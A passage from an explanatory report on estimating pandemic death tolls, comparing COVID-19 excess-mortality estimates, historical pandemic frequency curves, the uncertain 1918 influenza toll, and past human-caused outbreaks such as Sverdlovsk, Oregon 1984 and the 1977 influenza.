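Two of those predictors, reported deaths and test results, depend on the same weak testing that makes an estimate necessary. The countries without data may also differ from the others in ways the model doesn't capture. Msemburi and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the estimates for these countries with the greatest caution.

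### Three rival totals for 2020 and 2021

Countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for 2020 and 2021, including about 1.8 million for 2020. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), which sets out WHO's methods, cites two other sets of global estimates, one from the institute and one from *The Economist*. *The Economist* used machine learning to predict excess deaths where records were missing, and it published a wide range because the available data could not support a narrower one.

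| Estimate for 2020 and 2021 | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2022 | 14.83 million | 13.23–16.58 million |
| The institute, 2022 | 18.2 million | 17.1–19.6 million |
| The institute, 2024 revision | 15.9 million | 14.7–17.2 million |
| *The Economist*, to January 2022 | – | about 12–22 million |

All of these estimates are at least twice the reported number, which is therefore a large undercount beyond reasonable doubt. The size of the undercount is less clear. The 2022 intervals from WHO and the institute do not overlap, although both estimate the same quantity for the same two years. At least one interval was too narrow, because neither covers much of the uncertainty about which method to use.

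The institute's 2024 revision moved its estimate most of the way towards WHO's figure. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025) replaces all the institute's earlier mortality estimates. Where data are scarce, it now builds the effect of COVID-19 into the main mortality model instead of adding it from a separate one.

WHO has revised its estimate of excess deaths in 2020 both up and down. In May 2021, *The true death toll of COVID-19* (2021) put it at 3 million or more. The 2022 estimate was 4.47 million, with an interval of 3.91 to 5.07 million. *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reported that deaths in 2020 were 6.2% above the expected level, down from 8% in the earlier work. That implies roughly 3.5 million excess deaths, which is below the 2022 interval. The estimate for 2021 hardly changed, at 10.4 million. For 2020 to 2023,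 WHO now estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

The choice of death total changes the result of the earlier invented example, in which AI raised the yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.4 percentage points. If a successful attack killed as many people as COVID-19 did in its first two years, the counterfactual harm would be about 22,000 deaths a year using reported deaths, 59,000 using WHO's 2022 estimate and 73,000 using the institute's estimate from the same year.

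### The German correction

Germany registers nearly all deaths, so its excess deaths should have been among the easiest to calculate. WHO first estimated 195,000 for 2020 and 2021, which many people found surprisingly high. Msemburi and colleagues later reduced the estimate to 122,000.

The error was in the expected deaths. WHO adjusts a country's figures upwards when it judges that some deaths have gone unregistered. It had done so for Germany for 2016 to 2018 but not for 2019, which created a fall in 2019 that had never happened. The spline followed the fall and carried it forward, so the projection for 2020 and 2021 was too low. Invented numbers show the effect:

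| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Projection for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered deaths | 100,000 | 101,000 | 102,000 | 103,000 | 104,000 |
| With the first three years raised by about 3% | 103,000 | 104,000 | 105,000 | 103,000 | 101,000 |

If 110,000 people then die in 2020, the excess is 6,000 by the first row and 9,000 by the second.

To correct the German estimate, the team fitted a straight line to the unadjusted data. A spline fitted to the same data gave a similar answer, so the error came from combining a flexible curve with a false dip in the last year. The same change raised the estimate for Sweden from 11,300 to 13,400.

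Close to a million people die in Germany each year, so the correction raised expected deaths over the two years by only about 4%, but it reduced the excess by 37%. The original 95% interval ran from 161,000 to 229,000 and the corrected one from 101,000 to 143,000, so the two did not overlap. The original interval allowed for random variation around the curve but not for error in the curve itself. Germany is too small for this to have changed the global total much. The same kind of error would be much harder to notice in a country with poor records, because fewer people would have an independent idea of the correct figure.

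### India: half a million deaths, or four million

India affects the estimate of global COVID-19 deaths more than any other country. It officially recorded about 481,000 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but WHO estimates 4.74 million, nearly ten times as many and almost a third of its estimate for the world. The uncertainty interval for India, 3.31 to 6.45 million, is nearly as wide as the one for the whole world.

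WHO had death counts for only 17 of India's 36 states and territories. When it published the estimate in May 2022, India's health ministry said that it "strongly objects to use of mathematical models" for this purpose, Michigan Public (2022) reported. By then, researchers had reached similar numbers by other methods. *Three New Estimates of India's All-Cause Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) estimated excess deaths to June 2021 at 3.4 million from death registration in seven states, about 4 million from blood surveys of how many people had been infected combined with other countries' death rates per infection, and 4.9 million from a household survey of more than 800,000 people.

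In May 2025 the Indian government released its death registration figures for 2021, several years late. India registered 7.64 million deaths in 2019, 8.12 million in 2020 and 10.23 million in 2021, according to The Quint's *Will We Ever Know India's Actual COVID Death Toll?* The jump in 2021 is clear without a complicated model, but estimating excess deaths still requires a baseline, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

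| Expected registrations in 2020 and 2021 | Excess registrations |
|---|---|
| Same as the average of 2018 and 2019 | 3.7 million |
| Same as 2019 | 3.1 million |
| Rising each year by as much as from 2018 to 2019 | about 1.1 million |

The first row is a comparison by the news site Scroll, and the others follow from the registration figures. Registrations grew by roughly 600,000 between 2018 and 2019. If better registration caused most of that growth, it would have slowed as the register neared completeness, so the expected number in the last row is probably too high. *India's True COVID-19 Death Toll in 2021* (2025) projected the earlier trend more carefully and found 2.3 million excess deaths in 2021 alone, against 335,000 reported COVID-19 deaths that year.

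All these figures leave out unregistered deaths. Gupta and Banaji (2025), in *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India’s Covid-19 Tragedy?*, start from about 3 million excess registered deaths and conclude that there were more than 4 million excess deaths in total.

Because many deaths in India go unregistered, especially in the countryside, the government also surveys a sample of the population. From that survey, Scroll calculated 1.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, well below WHO's interval but still four times the official COVID-19 toll. Neither source is conclusive, because the register is incomplete and the survey covers only a sample. The evidence strongly supports a toll in the millions, but it is unclear whether the toll was closer to two million or five million.

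### Which errors more data would reduce

Better death registration would improve these estimates the most. India's interval is wide mainly because WHO had to infer the deaths in more than half of the country's states and territories. In Russia and the United States, which had complete counts, the intervals span only about 5% and 10% of the estimate. Registration data are useful even when they arrive years late, as India's did. Progress is slow, however. According to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), only 18% of countries were reporting mortality data to WHO within a year at the end of 2025, and nearly a third had never reported causes of death.

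More testing during an epidemic would reduce the number of missed cases, but few people can be tested afterwards. Under-reporting varies too much for analysts to estimate deaths by multiplying the confirmed count by a factor from another time or place. Among African countries with death records, Msemburi and colleagues found that excess deaths were about equal to reported COVID-19 deaths in Tunisia, 12 times as high in Egypt and more than 20 times as high in Algeria. The global factor also changed over time. WHO now puts it at nearly two in 2020 and about ten in 2023, by which time many countries had stopped testing widely. Applying the COVID-19 factor for 2020 and 2021, 2.74, to the confirmed influenza deaths of 2009 would give about 51,000 deaths, half the 100,000 cut-off. Applying the influenza factor of 15 to reported COVID-19 deaths would give 81 million.

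Whether indirect deaths count depends partly on how harm is defined. Deaths from disrupted medical care belong in the counterfactual harm of an attack, because they would not have happened without it. Their number depends on how hospitals and governments respond, so the COVID-19 figure, which is itself uncertain, may not carry over to another epidemic. Msemburi and colleagues argue that the virus directly caused most of the excess deaths in many countries, because places with little transmission, such as Australia and New Zealand, had little excess mortality. WHO's 2026 report attributes a larger share to indirect deaths. As quoted in Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026), it says a high proportion of indirect deaths appears to have driven the widening gap between excess and reported deaths in 2021, with under-reporting more important after 2022. Better cause-of-death records would help separate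 indirect deaths from unreported COVID-19 deaths, but in 2023 only about one in five deaths worldwide had a meaningful recorded cause.

The projected baseline would benefit least from more data. Extra years of records reduce random error, but they cannot show how many people would have died in 2020 without a pandemic. Germany's good records did not prevent a large mistake. Comparing several models, as the institute did, at least shows how much the baseline depends on the choice of model.

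Deaths from small epidemics are the hardest to distinguish from the baseline. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people in one year would add less than 0.2% to the world's 60 million annual deaths, far too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Simonsen and colleagues could not detect the 2009 pandemic in all-cause deaths in most of the countries they studied. For an epidemic near the 100,000 cut-off, researchers would probably have to use narrower causes of death or case counts, both of which need to be scaled up.

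## The record of past epidemics: how often natural pandemics come and how many they kill

Researchers also need to know how often pandemics occur to turn death tolls into a long-run average. Severe pandemics are so rare that one lifetime provides almost no evidence of their frequency, and researchers instead use centuries of history or computer simulations. Four published estimates differ about tenfold in the average yearly deaths they imply.

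*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) fits a curve to epidemics of all kinds since 1600. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses a corrected version of that curve to estimate what future pandemics will cost. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) considers only influenza. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) simulates outbreaks instead of fitting a curve to past ones.

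| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly chance of a large pandemic | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemics of all kinds, 1600–1945 | 1.7% for one as intense as COVID-19 | Not given |
| Glennerster and colleagues | The same record, corrected | About 1% for one as intense as COVID-19 | About 240,000 (implied) |
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza since 1700 | 1.6% for one that kills over 0.1% of humanity | 720,000 |
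| Madhav and colleagues | Simulated influenza and coronavirus outbreaks | 2–3% for one as deadly as COVID-19 | 2.5 million |

Adding these averages to the 8.2 million deaths from infectious disease in a typical year gives a long-run natural baseline of 8.4 to 10.7 million deaths a year.

### Exceedance probability

An exceedance probability is the chance that an event of at least a given size will begin in a given year. Insurers use it for floods and earthquakes. Madhav and colleagues give these figures for pandemics of respiratory disease:

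| Deaths worldwide | Chance in one year | Average gap between events | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% | 16 years | 80% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% | 24 years | 66% |
| 25 million or more | 2.6% | 38 years | 48% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% | 167 years | 14% |

Each row includes the rows below it, so the chance of a pandemic that kills between 25 and 100 million people is 2.6% minus 0.6%, or 2% a year. The last column is based on a constant yearly risk, with each year independent of the others. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance. A "once in 100 years" pandemic has a 1% chance of starting every year, including the year after the last one.

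To get average yearly deaths from such a curve, researchers multiply the yearly chance of each size of pandemic by its death toll and add up the results. In the simulations, for example, pandemics that kill 8 to 50 million people have a 3.1% chance of occurring each year and kill 23 million on average, so they contribute about 720,000 deaths a year to the total of 2.5 million.

### A curve fitted to 395 epidemics

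Marani and colleagues collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted their curve only to the 395 up to 1945, because they wanted epidemics that had run their course without modern vaccines or treatments. They also excluded diseases that were still active. As a result, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, the two deadliest pandemics of the past half-century, did not affect the curve's shape.

Historical sources give a death toll and a duration for 182 of the 395 epidemics. Another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each. Only dates are available for the remaining 105, which the researchers treated as small.

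They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events:

*chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i = 0.38 × (1 + ξ(i − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)*

Here *i* is in deaths per thousand people per year, and μ (0.001) is the lowest intensity the curve covers, a level that about 38% of the epidemics exceeded. The parameter σ (0.0113) sets the curve's scale, and ξ (1.4) sets how slowly it falls. Under this formula, doubling the intensity reduces the chance by only about 39% for large epidemics.

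The formula gives the chance that a single epidemic reaches a given intensity, so the researchers also needed the number of epidemics per year, which had varied ninefold over the centuries. They assumed that the mix of small and large epidemics stays constant as the number changes, and they used the number from 2000 to 2019 for the present. On this basis, a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years. Around 1918, when epidemics were more frequent, a pandemic as intense as that influenza would have been expected once in 91 years.

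In March 2023 the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. Glennerster and colleagues used the corrected work. They found seven epidemics in the most recent 20 years and estimated that a pandemic of COVID-19's intensity occurs once in 105 years. The recurrence times from 2021 imply nearly twice as many recent epidemics, so a change in that count probably explains most of the difference between the 2021 estimate and the later one.

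All the present-day probabilities rise and fall with the number of recent epidemics, and seven is a small sample. Seven epidemics in 20 years is consistent with a true rate of about three to fourteen per 20 years. Across that range, the average from this curve would be between 100,000 and 500,000 deaths a year.

Glennerster and colleagues state the expected harm in money. Deaths account for $519 billion of their $712 billion in yearly losses, according to the breakdown in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues, 2025). They value a life at $1.3 million, a figure that grows by 1.6% a year, and discount future losses at 4%. Working backwards from those numbers gives about 240,000 deaths a year, and so does adding up the deaths under the curve itself. (Simply dividing $519 billion by $1.3 million gives 400,000, which is too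 high because it ignores the growth in the value of a life.)

### Influenza and the heavy tail

Influenza pandemics have occurred fairly regularly for three centuries. Fan and colleagues cite historical work that identifies 12 to 17 of them between 1700 and 2000. Six of these killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1%.

For pandemics that kill less than 0.1% of humanity, they assumed two per century with an average toll of 0.025%, or about 1.8 million people in 2015. Such pandemics add only 37,000 deaths a year to the average. For more severe pandemics, they had only one historical case, so they used results from a commercial influenza model that the company AIR Worldwide built for insurers. They estimated a yearly chance of 1.6% and an average toll of 0.58% of humanity, or about 43 million people, which adds 680,000 deaths a year. The total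 is 720,000 deaths a year, with a range of 430,000 to 1 million, and about 95% of it comes from the severe pandemics.

Estimates for the largest pandemics depend heavily on the choice of curve. Fan and colleagues used a heavy-tailed curve, in which rare, very large events make up much of the average. They compared it with an exponential curve, which falls much faster, after adjusting both to give the same expected deaths from severe pandemics.

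| Size of pandemic today | Average gap, heavy-tailed curve | Average gap, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7 million deaths | 63 years | 10 years |
| A repeat of the 1918 virus (21–33 million deaths) | 175 years | 150 years |
| Perhaps 100 million deaths | 875 years | 27 million years |

The two curves give nearly the same estimate for a repeat of 1918, but their estimates for a pandemic a few times larger differ by a factor of about 30,000. Fan and colleagues rejected the exponential curve because AIR's model gave a return time of 1,000 years for the largest size. They were comparing the curves with another model rather than with data, because the historical record has no influenza pandemic that could test the bottom row.

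### 100,000 versions of next year

Madhav and colleagues thought the historical record too short and patchy for this kind of curve-fitting. Most of them worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an epidemic modelling business. They simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. For each one, the model draws the number of new outbreaks, where they start and how severe the disease is from ranges based on past outbreaks and published studies. It then simulates how the infection spreads between countries, using population and travel data and allowing for vaccines and other responses. One simulated pandemic starts in Canada and kills 12 million people, while another starts in Turkey and kills 83 million.

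The average of 2.5 million deaths a year includes about 1.6 million from influenza and 890,000 from new coronaviruses. The researchers modelled Ebola and similar fevers separately and estimated 26,000 deaths a year. They left out diseases that circulate constantly, diseases carried by insects, bacterial diseases and viruses not yet known to science. They also excluded deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, so the estimate is a baseline for natural epidemics only. Because of these omissions, they describe their result as a lower bound.

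The historical record gives some reason to suspect the simulated risk is too high. If the chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least 10 million deaths had been 4.2% in every year from 1918 to 2024, we would expect four or five such pandemics. There were two, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the model, especially as it describes a larger and better-connected population than the historical one. The company has not released all the data and code, so outsiders cannot easily find out why its estimate is higher than the others.

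The often-quoted 2–3% yearly chance of another COVID-19 is based on reported deaths. It compares the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022 with the deaths they would report in the simulated pandemics. The study's other results include unreported deaths. When these are counted, COVID-19 killed 11 to 12 million people directly in its first two years and more afterwards, which puts the yearly chance of another at roughly 3% to 4%. Combining the 2–3% figure with a death toll based on excess mortality therefore mixes a probability based on reported deaths with a toll that includes unreported ones.

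Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues published the final version of the study with the World Bank in 2025, with the average and the 2–3% figure unchanged. In a chapter of the same World Bank volume, Glennerster, Che and colleagues present this estimate alongside the older ones without choosing between them.

### What happens above 100 million deaths

In the simulations, only 0.6% of years have a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people, but those years account for 45% of all deaths. The average annual death toll therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats those years.

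| Treatment of pandemics above 100 million deaths | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 2.5 million |
| Count each as exactly 100 million | 2.0 million |
| Leave them out | 1.4 million |

The curve from Marani and colleagues is even more sensitive to its upper end. Each doubling of intensity doubles the deaths but reduces the chance by only 39%, so each successive size band contributes about 22% more to the average than the one before. The average therefore keeps growing as larger epidemics are included, and the curve's only natural limit is the death of everyone on Earth. With the heavy-tailed curve for influenza, each doubling reduces the chance by about 60%, so successive bands contribute less and less and the average levels off even without a limit.

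Glennerster and colleagues capped pandemic intensity at that of the 1918 influenza, using the highest credible toll for 1918, 100 million. Without that cap, the average rises from 240,000 to about 850,000 deaths a year. The whole increase comes from pandemics worse than any in the record they used. Marani and colleagues estimated in an earlier conference abstract that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years, but the main text of their journal article doesn't include this estimate. A curve fitted to much smaller epidemics is poor evidence for such a figure because it can't show whether the same pattern holds for pandemics that large.

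Averaging the deaths in the historical record would avoid the choice of curve, but the result would probably be too low, because most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution miss the rare events that contribute most of the deaths. The risk researchers Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, whose 2020 work Madhav and colleagues cite on tail risk, argue that the sample average is therefore a bad guide to the true average.

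In the simulations, pandemics with more than 50 million deaths have a yearly chance of about 1.4% and cause 68% of all simulated deaths. About one century in four would pass without one. A historian who averaged the deaths in such a century would typically get about 800,000 a year, a third of the true figure in the simulations, and could not detect the mistake from that century's records. A century that happened to include a pandemic of 300 million deaths would give an average that was too high.

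### The toll of the 1918 influenza

The 1918 influenza is the main historical evidence about severe pandemics, and its death toll is uncertain by a factor of about six. A 2018 reassessment led by Peter Spreeuwenberg put it at about 17 million, while the highest estimates reach 100 million. Marani and colleagues used 32 million, the midpoint of a range published in 1991. The 2017 journal version of *Pandemic risk* calls 20 million almost certainly too low, because India alone lost about 14 million people. That would be 70% of the deaths, which is unlikely for a country with 18% of the world's population.

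The death toll matters most where researchers use it as a cap. The next table applies three death tolls to the corrected curve from Glennerster and colleagues and keeps everything else the same.

| Deaths in 1918–1920 | Deaths per thousand people per year | Chance of an equally intense pandemic now | Average deaths a year if the cap is set here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 3.0 | 1 in 500 a year | 130,000 |
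| 32 million | 5.7 | 1 in 800 a year | 165,000 |
| 100 million | 17.8 | 1 in 1,800 a year | 240,000 |

If the 1918 pandemic killed more people, another one that deadly is less likely, but the average is higher because the cap then allows for worse pandemics. The 1918 toll has less effect on the shape of the curve, which is based on many epidemics. Marani and colleagues tested this by randomly changing every epidemic's intensity by up to 50% up or down, and the results barely changed. For 1918, that test covers tolls from 16 to 48 million, which includes the lowest estimate but not the highest.

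"Another 1918" can also mean two things today. A pandemic that killed the same share of the present population would kill between 87 and 433 million people, by Madhav and colleagues' conversion of the 1918 range of 20 to 100 million deaths. If the same virus returned, modern medicine would save many of the people it infected, and the insurance model estimates 21 to 33 million deaths. An estimator who takes the frequency from one definition and the death toll from the other could get an average several times too high or too low.

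Madhav and colleagues give a yearly chance below 0.001% for a pandemic that kills as large a share of the population as the 1918 pandemic did. Their main results, however, give a yearly chance of 0.8% for a pandemic that kills more than 80 million people. The figures differ partly because the first uses reported deaths. The first figure may also contain an error, since the ten-year chance printed beside it, less than 1%, would fit a yearly chance of 0.1%.

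### Deaths per year of an epidemic and deaths per event

Marani and colleagues measure how many people an epidemic kills per year while it lasts, whereas Madhav and colleagues measure how many it kills in total. The two measures are easy to confuse, and confusing them can produce large errors.

Suppose two epidemics each kill 9 million people, one in a single year and the other over three years. On the intensity scale, the first counts as 9 million deaths a year and the second as 3 million, so the second looks like a smaller, more common epidemic.

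COVID-19 killed 3.55 million people in its first 72 weeks, by official counts. Marani and colleagues converted this to a rate of about 2.5 million deaths a year. Righetti gives 2.5 million as the number of recorded deaths in those 72 weeks, apparently mistaking the yearly rate for the total.

The same confusion could affect the average of 240,000. Marani and colleagues describe their yearly numbers as counts of new epidemics. If each epidemic enters the calculation only in the year it emerges, multiplying its chance by its intensity counts only one year of its deaths. In that case, if severe pandemics last two years on average, the true figure would be about 480,000. This would close much of the gap with the estimate for influenza, but not the gap with the simulations.

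An estimate of deaths per successful attack has to use the toll of a single pandemic, not the long-run annual average. In Fan and colleagues' model, the average is 720,000 deaths a year, but a severe pandemic kills about 43 million people, 60 times as many. The average already includes the low chance that a pandemic happens, so multiplying it by the chance of an attack would discount for rarity twice.

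### Do old epidemics still describe the present risk?

Most epidemics in the record since 1600 happened before antibiotics, intensive care and most vaccines existed. Antibiotics have sharply reduced plague and other bacterial epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues found that the rate of epidemics over the latest 20 years was historically low, and they argue that estimates based on longer periods may overstate the risk by giving too little weight to medical progress. They say this partly explains why their expected losses, which cover every disease, are lower than an earlier estimate for influenza alone.

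The argument is weaker for influenza. Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out that no medical advance has reduced influenza pandemics as much as antibiotics reduced bacterial ones, and that the pattern of outbreaks has been fairly constant for 300 years. Better treatment should still reduce deaths in an influenza pandemic, as the modelled death toll for a return of the 1918 virus suggests.

Other changes raise the risk. People and livestock are in closer contact with wild animals, so viruses have more chances to infect humans, and air travel then spreads infections before anyone notices them. Madhav and colleagues describe how one guest at a Hong Kong hotel in 2003 infected ten people with SARS, a coronavirus disease. Six of the ten took international flights, and within days of Hong Kong's first reported case there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Madhav and colleagues also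 cite evidence that outbreaks of some high-priority animal viruses are growing exponentially in frequency and severity.

Some of that growth may come from better detection. Madhav and colleagues found that the estimated tail of animal-virus outbreaks became heavier as they added data from 1995 to 2020. Outbreaks may have become worse, or the longer record may include more of the rare large ones that were always possible. They think both explanations are probably partly right. Better detection makes the change harder to interpret because it adds small outbreaks to the record and also reveals more cases in large ones.

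The method used by Marani and colleagues can account for a change in the number of epidemics. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the gap between pandemics of 1918's intensity would fall from 400 years to 127 on their original figures. But the method cannot account for a change in the mix of small and large epidemics, which they assume has stayed the same since 1600. That assumption seems doubtful, because modern public health may stop many small outbreaks while air travel helps the few that escape spread worldwide. In that case, the low number of recent epidemics would make the risk of a severe pandemic look smaller than it is. Fast vaccine development could have the opposite effect by shortening the longest pandemics.

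COVID-19 illustrates how much the response to a pandemic affects its death toll. Marani and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that, without restrictions, some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths. With eight times as many deaths worldwide, the pandemic would have counted as a once-in-209-years event on their original curve instead of a once-in-59-years event. Most of the epidemics used to fit the curve met a much weaker response, so comparing their death tolls with COVID-19's actual toll makes COVID-19 look more ordinary than it was.

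Madhav and colleagues think the risk over the next few decades is probably higher than their estimates, which assume it stays constant, although those estimates also ignore future improvements in vaccines and surveillance. There is fairly strong evidence that animal-to-human outbreaks have become more frequent, but it is much less clear that severe pandemics have, because there have been too few to show a trend.

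## Sverdlovsk, Oregon and the 1977 influenza: human-caused outbreaks taken for natural ones

Estimates of natural and human-caused risk both assume that past outbreaks were classified correctly. Soviet officials in 1979 and Oregon health officials in 1984 gave ordinary explanations for outbreaks that people had caused, accidentally in the Soviet case and deliberately in Oregon. The 1977 influenza epidemic probably also began with a human mistake. It is the only one of the three that may have killed 100,000 people, and its origin is the hardest to establish.

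### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917. US agencies suspected an accidental release from a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. Several scientists who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

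Some of those scientists went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate families, and from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

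The researchers knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and the researchers counted them at home, which brought the total to 60. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into the strip. Counting the three patients at home slightly favoured the researchers' conclusion, but the pattern was clear without them.

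The date of exposure comes from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. The city airport's records show that a northerly wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, and at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illness. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the airport's reports showed wind from that direction. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 km away, all on the same line.

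Contaminated meat would have made people ill based on where they bought and ate it, so it cannot easily explain a pattern of cases that followed the wind. Russian pathologists had also found signs during autopsies that the victims inhaled the bacteria. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why no patient was younger than 24, but the map, the wind and the autopsies together make a very strong case for a leak. The death toll is less certain, but Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, cite witnesses who put it at about 105.

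### Oregon, 1984

In September and October 1984, 751 people caught salmonella after eating or working at restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. Nobody died. Health officials at first blamed food handlers, who often cause such outbreaks by accident.

Thomas Török and colleagues described the investigation in a 1997 article. The illnesses came in two waves, and most were linked to ten restaurants. Investigators looked for a water supply, food item or supplier that all ten shared and found none. Some restaurant workers were infected, but the investigators found no evidence that these workers had started the outbreak.

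These findings weakened the ordinary explanations but did not show what had happened. About a year later, a criminal investigation found that members of a religious commune had deliberately contaminated food. A salmonella strain from the commune's laboratory was indistinguishable from the one that had made people ill. Without the investigation, health records would probably still list the 751 cases as ordinary food poisoning.

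### The influenza strain that came back

Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so strains from different decades are usually easy to tell apart. The H1N1 type stopped circulating in people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in northern China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 26, because older people had largely kept their immunity from the 1950s.

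*The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) compared a surface protein of the 1977 virus with the same protein in older strains. The closest matches dated from 1948 to 1951. The paper describes them as 98.4% identical, with four differences among 566 amino acids, but four differences would make them 99.3% identical. By either figure, the virus had changed far too little to have been spreading among people for about 25 years.

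A close match with an old strain doesn't always prove a laboratory origin. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, sickened at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory still used, and many investigators suspected an escape. But the same virus caused more outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it. Dhawan and colleagues report that this led the investigators to reconsider, although nobody knows how the virus could have stayed the same in nature for so long. A close match is stronger evidence of a laboratory origin for influenza, because scientists have tracked how quickly it changes over many decades.

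Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the most likely source of the 1977 virus. In 1976 a related H1N1 virus from pigs infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army base, and researchers in several countries became interested in H1N1 vaccines again. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that in April that year, experts at a WHO meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus, in case they spread. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu later told a colleague, Peter Palese, that the epidemic had come from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits in the Far East. This is the most direct testimony available, but Chu made the remark privately and it was reported second-hand. Some samples from 1977 also had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains.

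An ordinary laboratory accident is also possible. WHO rejected that explanation at the time because scientists in Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Those scientists had good reason to deny responsibility, so their statements are weak evidence. A better objection is that nearly identical viruses turned up in three parts of northern China at almost the same time, which a single accident would not easily produce.

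Deliberate release has the least support. The Soviet Union did have a large biological weapons programme, and the virus hit people of military age hard. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of cadets fell ill within nine days. However, any H1N1 strain from around 1950 would have hit young adults hardest, however it returned. Rozo and Gronvall consider deliberate release unlikely but cannot rule it out.

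Opinion about the origin has also shifted for reasons other than evidence. Rozo and Gronvall found 41 publications that reached a conclusion about the 1977 virus. The more recent ones were more likely to blame a laboratory accident, and the two researchers think this was influenced by politics, including the dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Martin Furmanski objected in a letter that it mattered little which laboratory was responsible. Rozo and Gronvall answered in *Reply to "The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards"* that he had mischaracterised their findings. Whether the cause was a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory leak doesn't affect a count of human-caused epidemics, because both are accidental releases.

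### How an outbreak stands out from ordinary disease

Health agencies look for unusual outbreaks by comparing reported cases with the number they expect for a given place and time of year. They set an alarm level somewhat above the expected number and investigate when reports reach it.

Polio in Idaho in 1955 shows how well this can work. The state usually had about 11 cases between April and June, but that year it had 88. Investigators attributed 84 of them to Cutter Laboratories' vaccine, some batches of which contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues note that people who received other manufacturers' vaccines showed no such increase. The authorities withdrew the Cutter vaccine on 27 April, less than two weeks after its use began.

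The expected number of cases matters so much because ordinary variation grows with it. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation, which measures the usual weekly variation, is about the square root of the expected number. Suppose an agency sets its alarm three standard deviations above the expected number, and a release then causes 50 extra cases in one week.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
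|---|---|---|
| Expected cases in a week | 2 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 71 |
| Alarm level | 7 | 5,213 |
| Cases with the extra 50 | 52 | 5,050 |
| Does the alarm go off? | Yes | No |

Chance alone would produce at least 5,050 cases of the common disease in about one week out of four. Real case counts vary more than this because cases cluster and are affected by weather and school holidays, so 50 extra cases would be even harder to notice.

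The agency can detect the same 50 cases by looking at a smaller area. If the 5,000 cases are spread evenly over 1,000 districts, the agency expects five a week in each district, and the alarm level there is 12, so 50 extra cases in a single district would be obvious. This effect helped investigators in Sverdlovsk and Idaho, where few people would normally have had the disease. Testing for a particular strain has the same effect, because the expected number of cases from a strain that has disappeared is zero.

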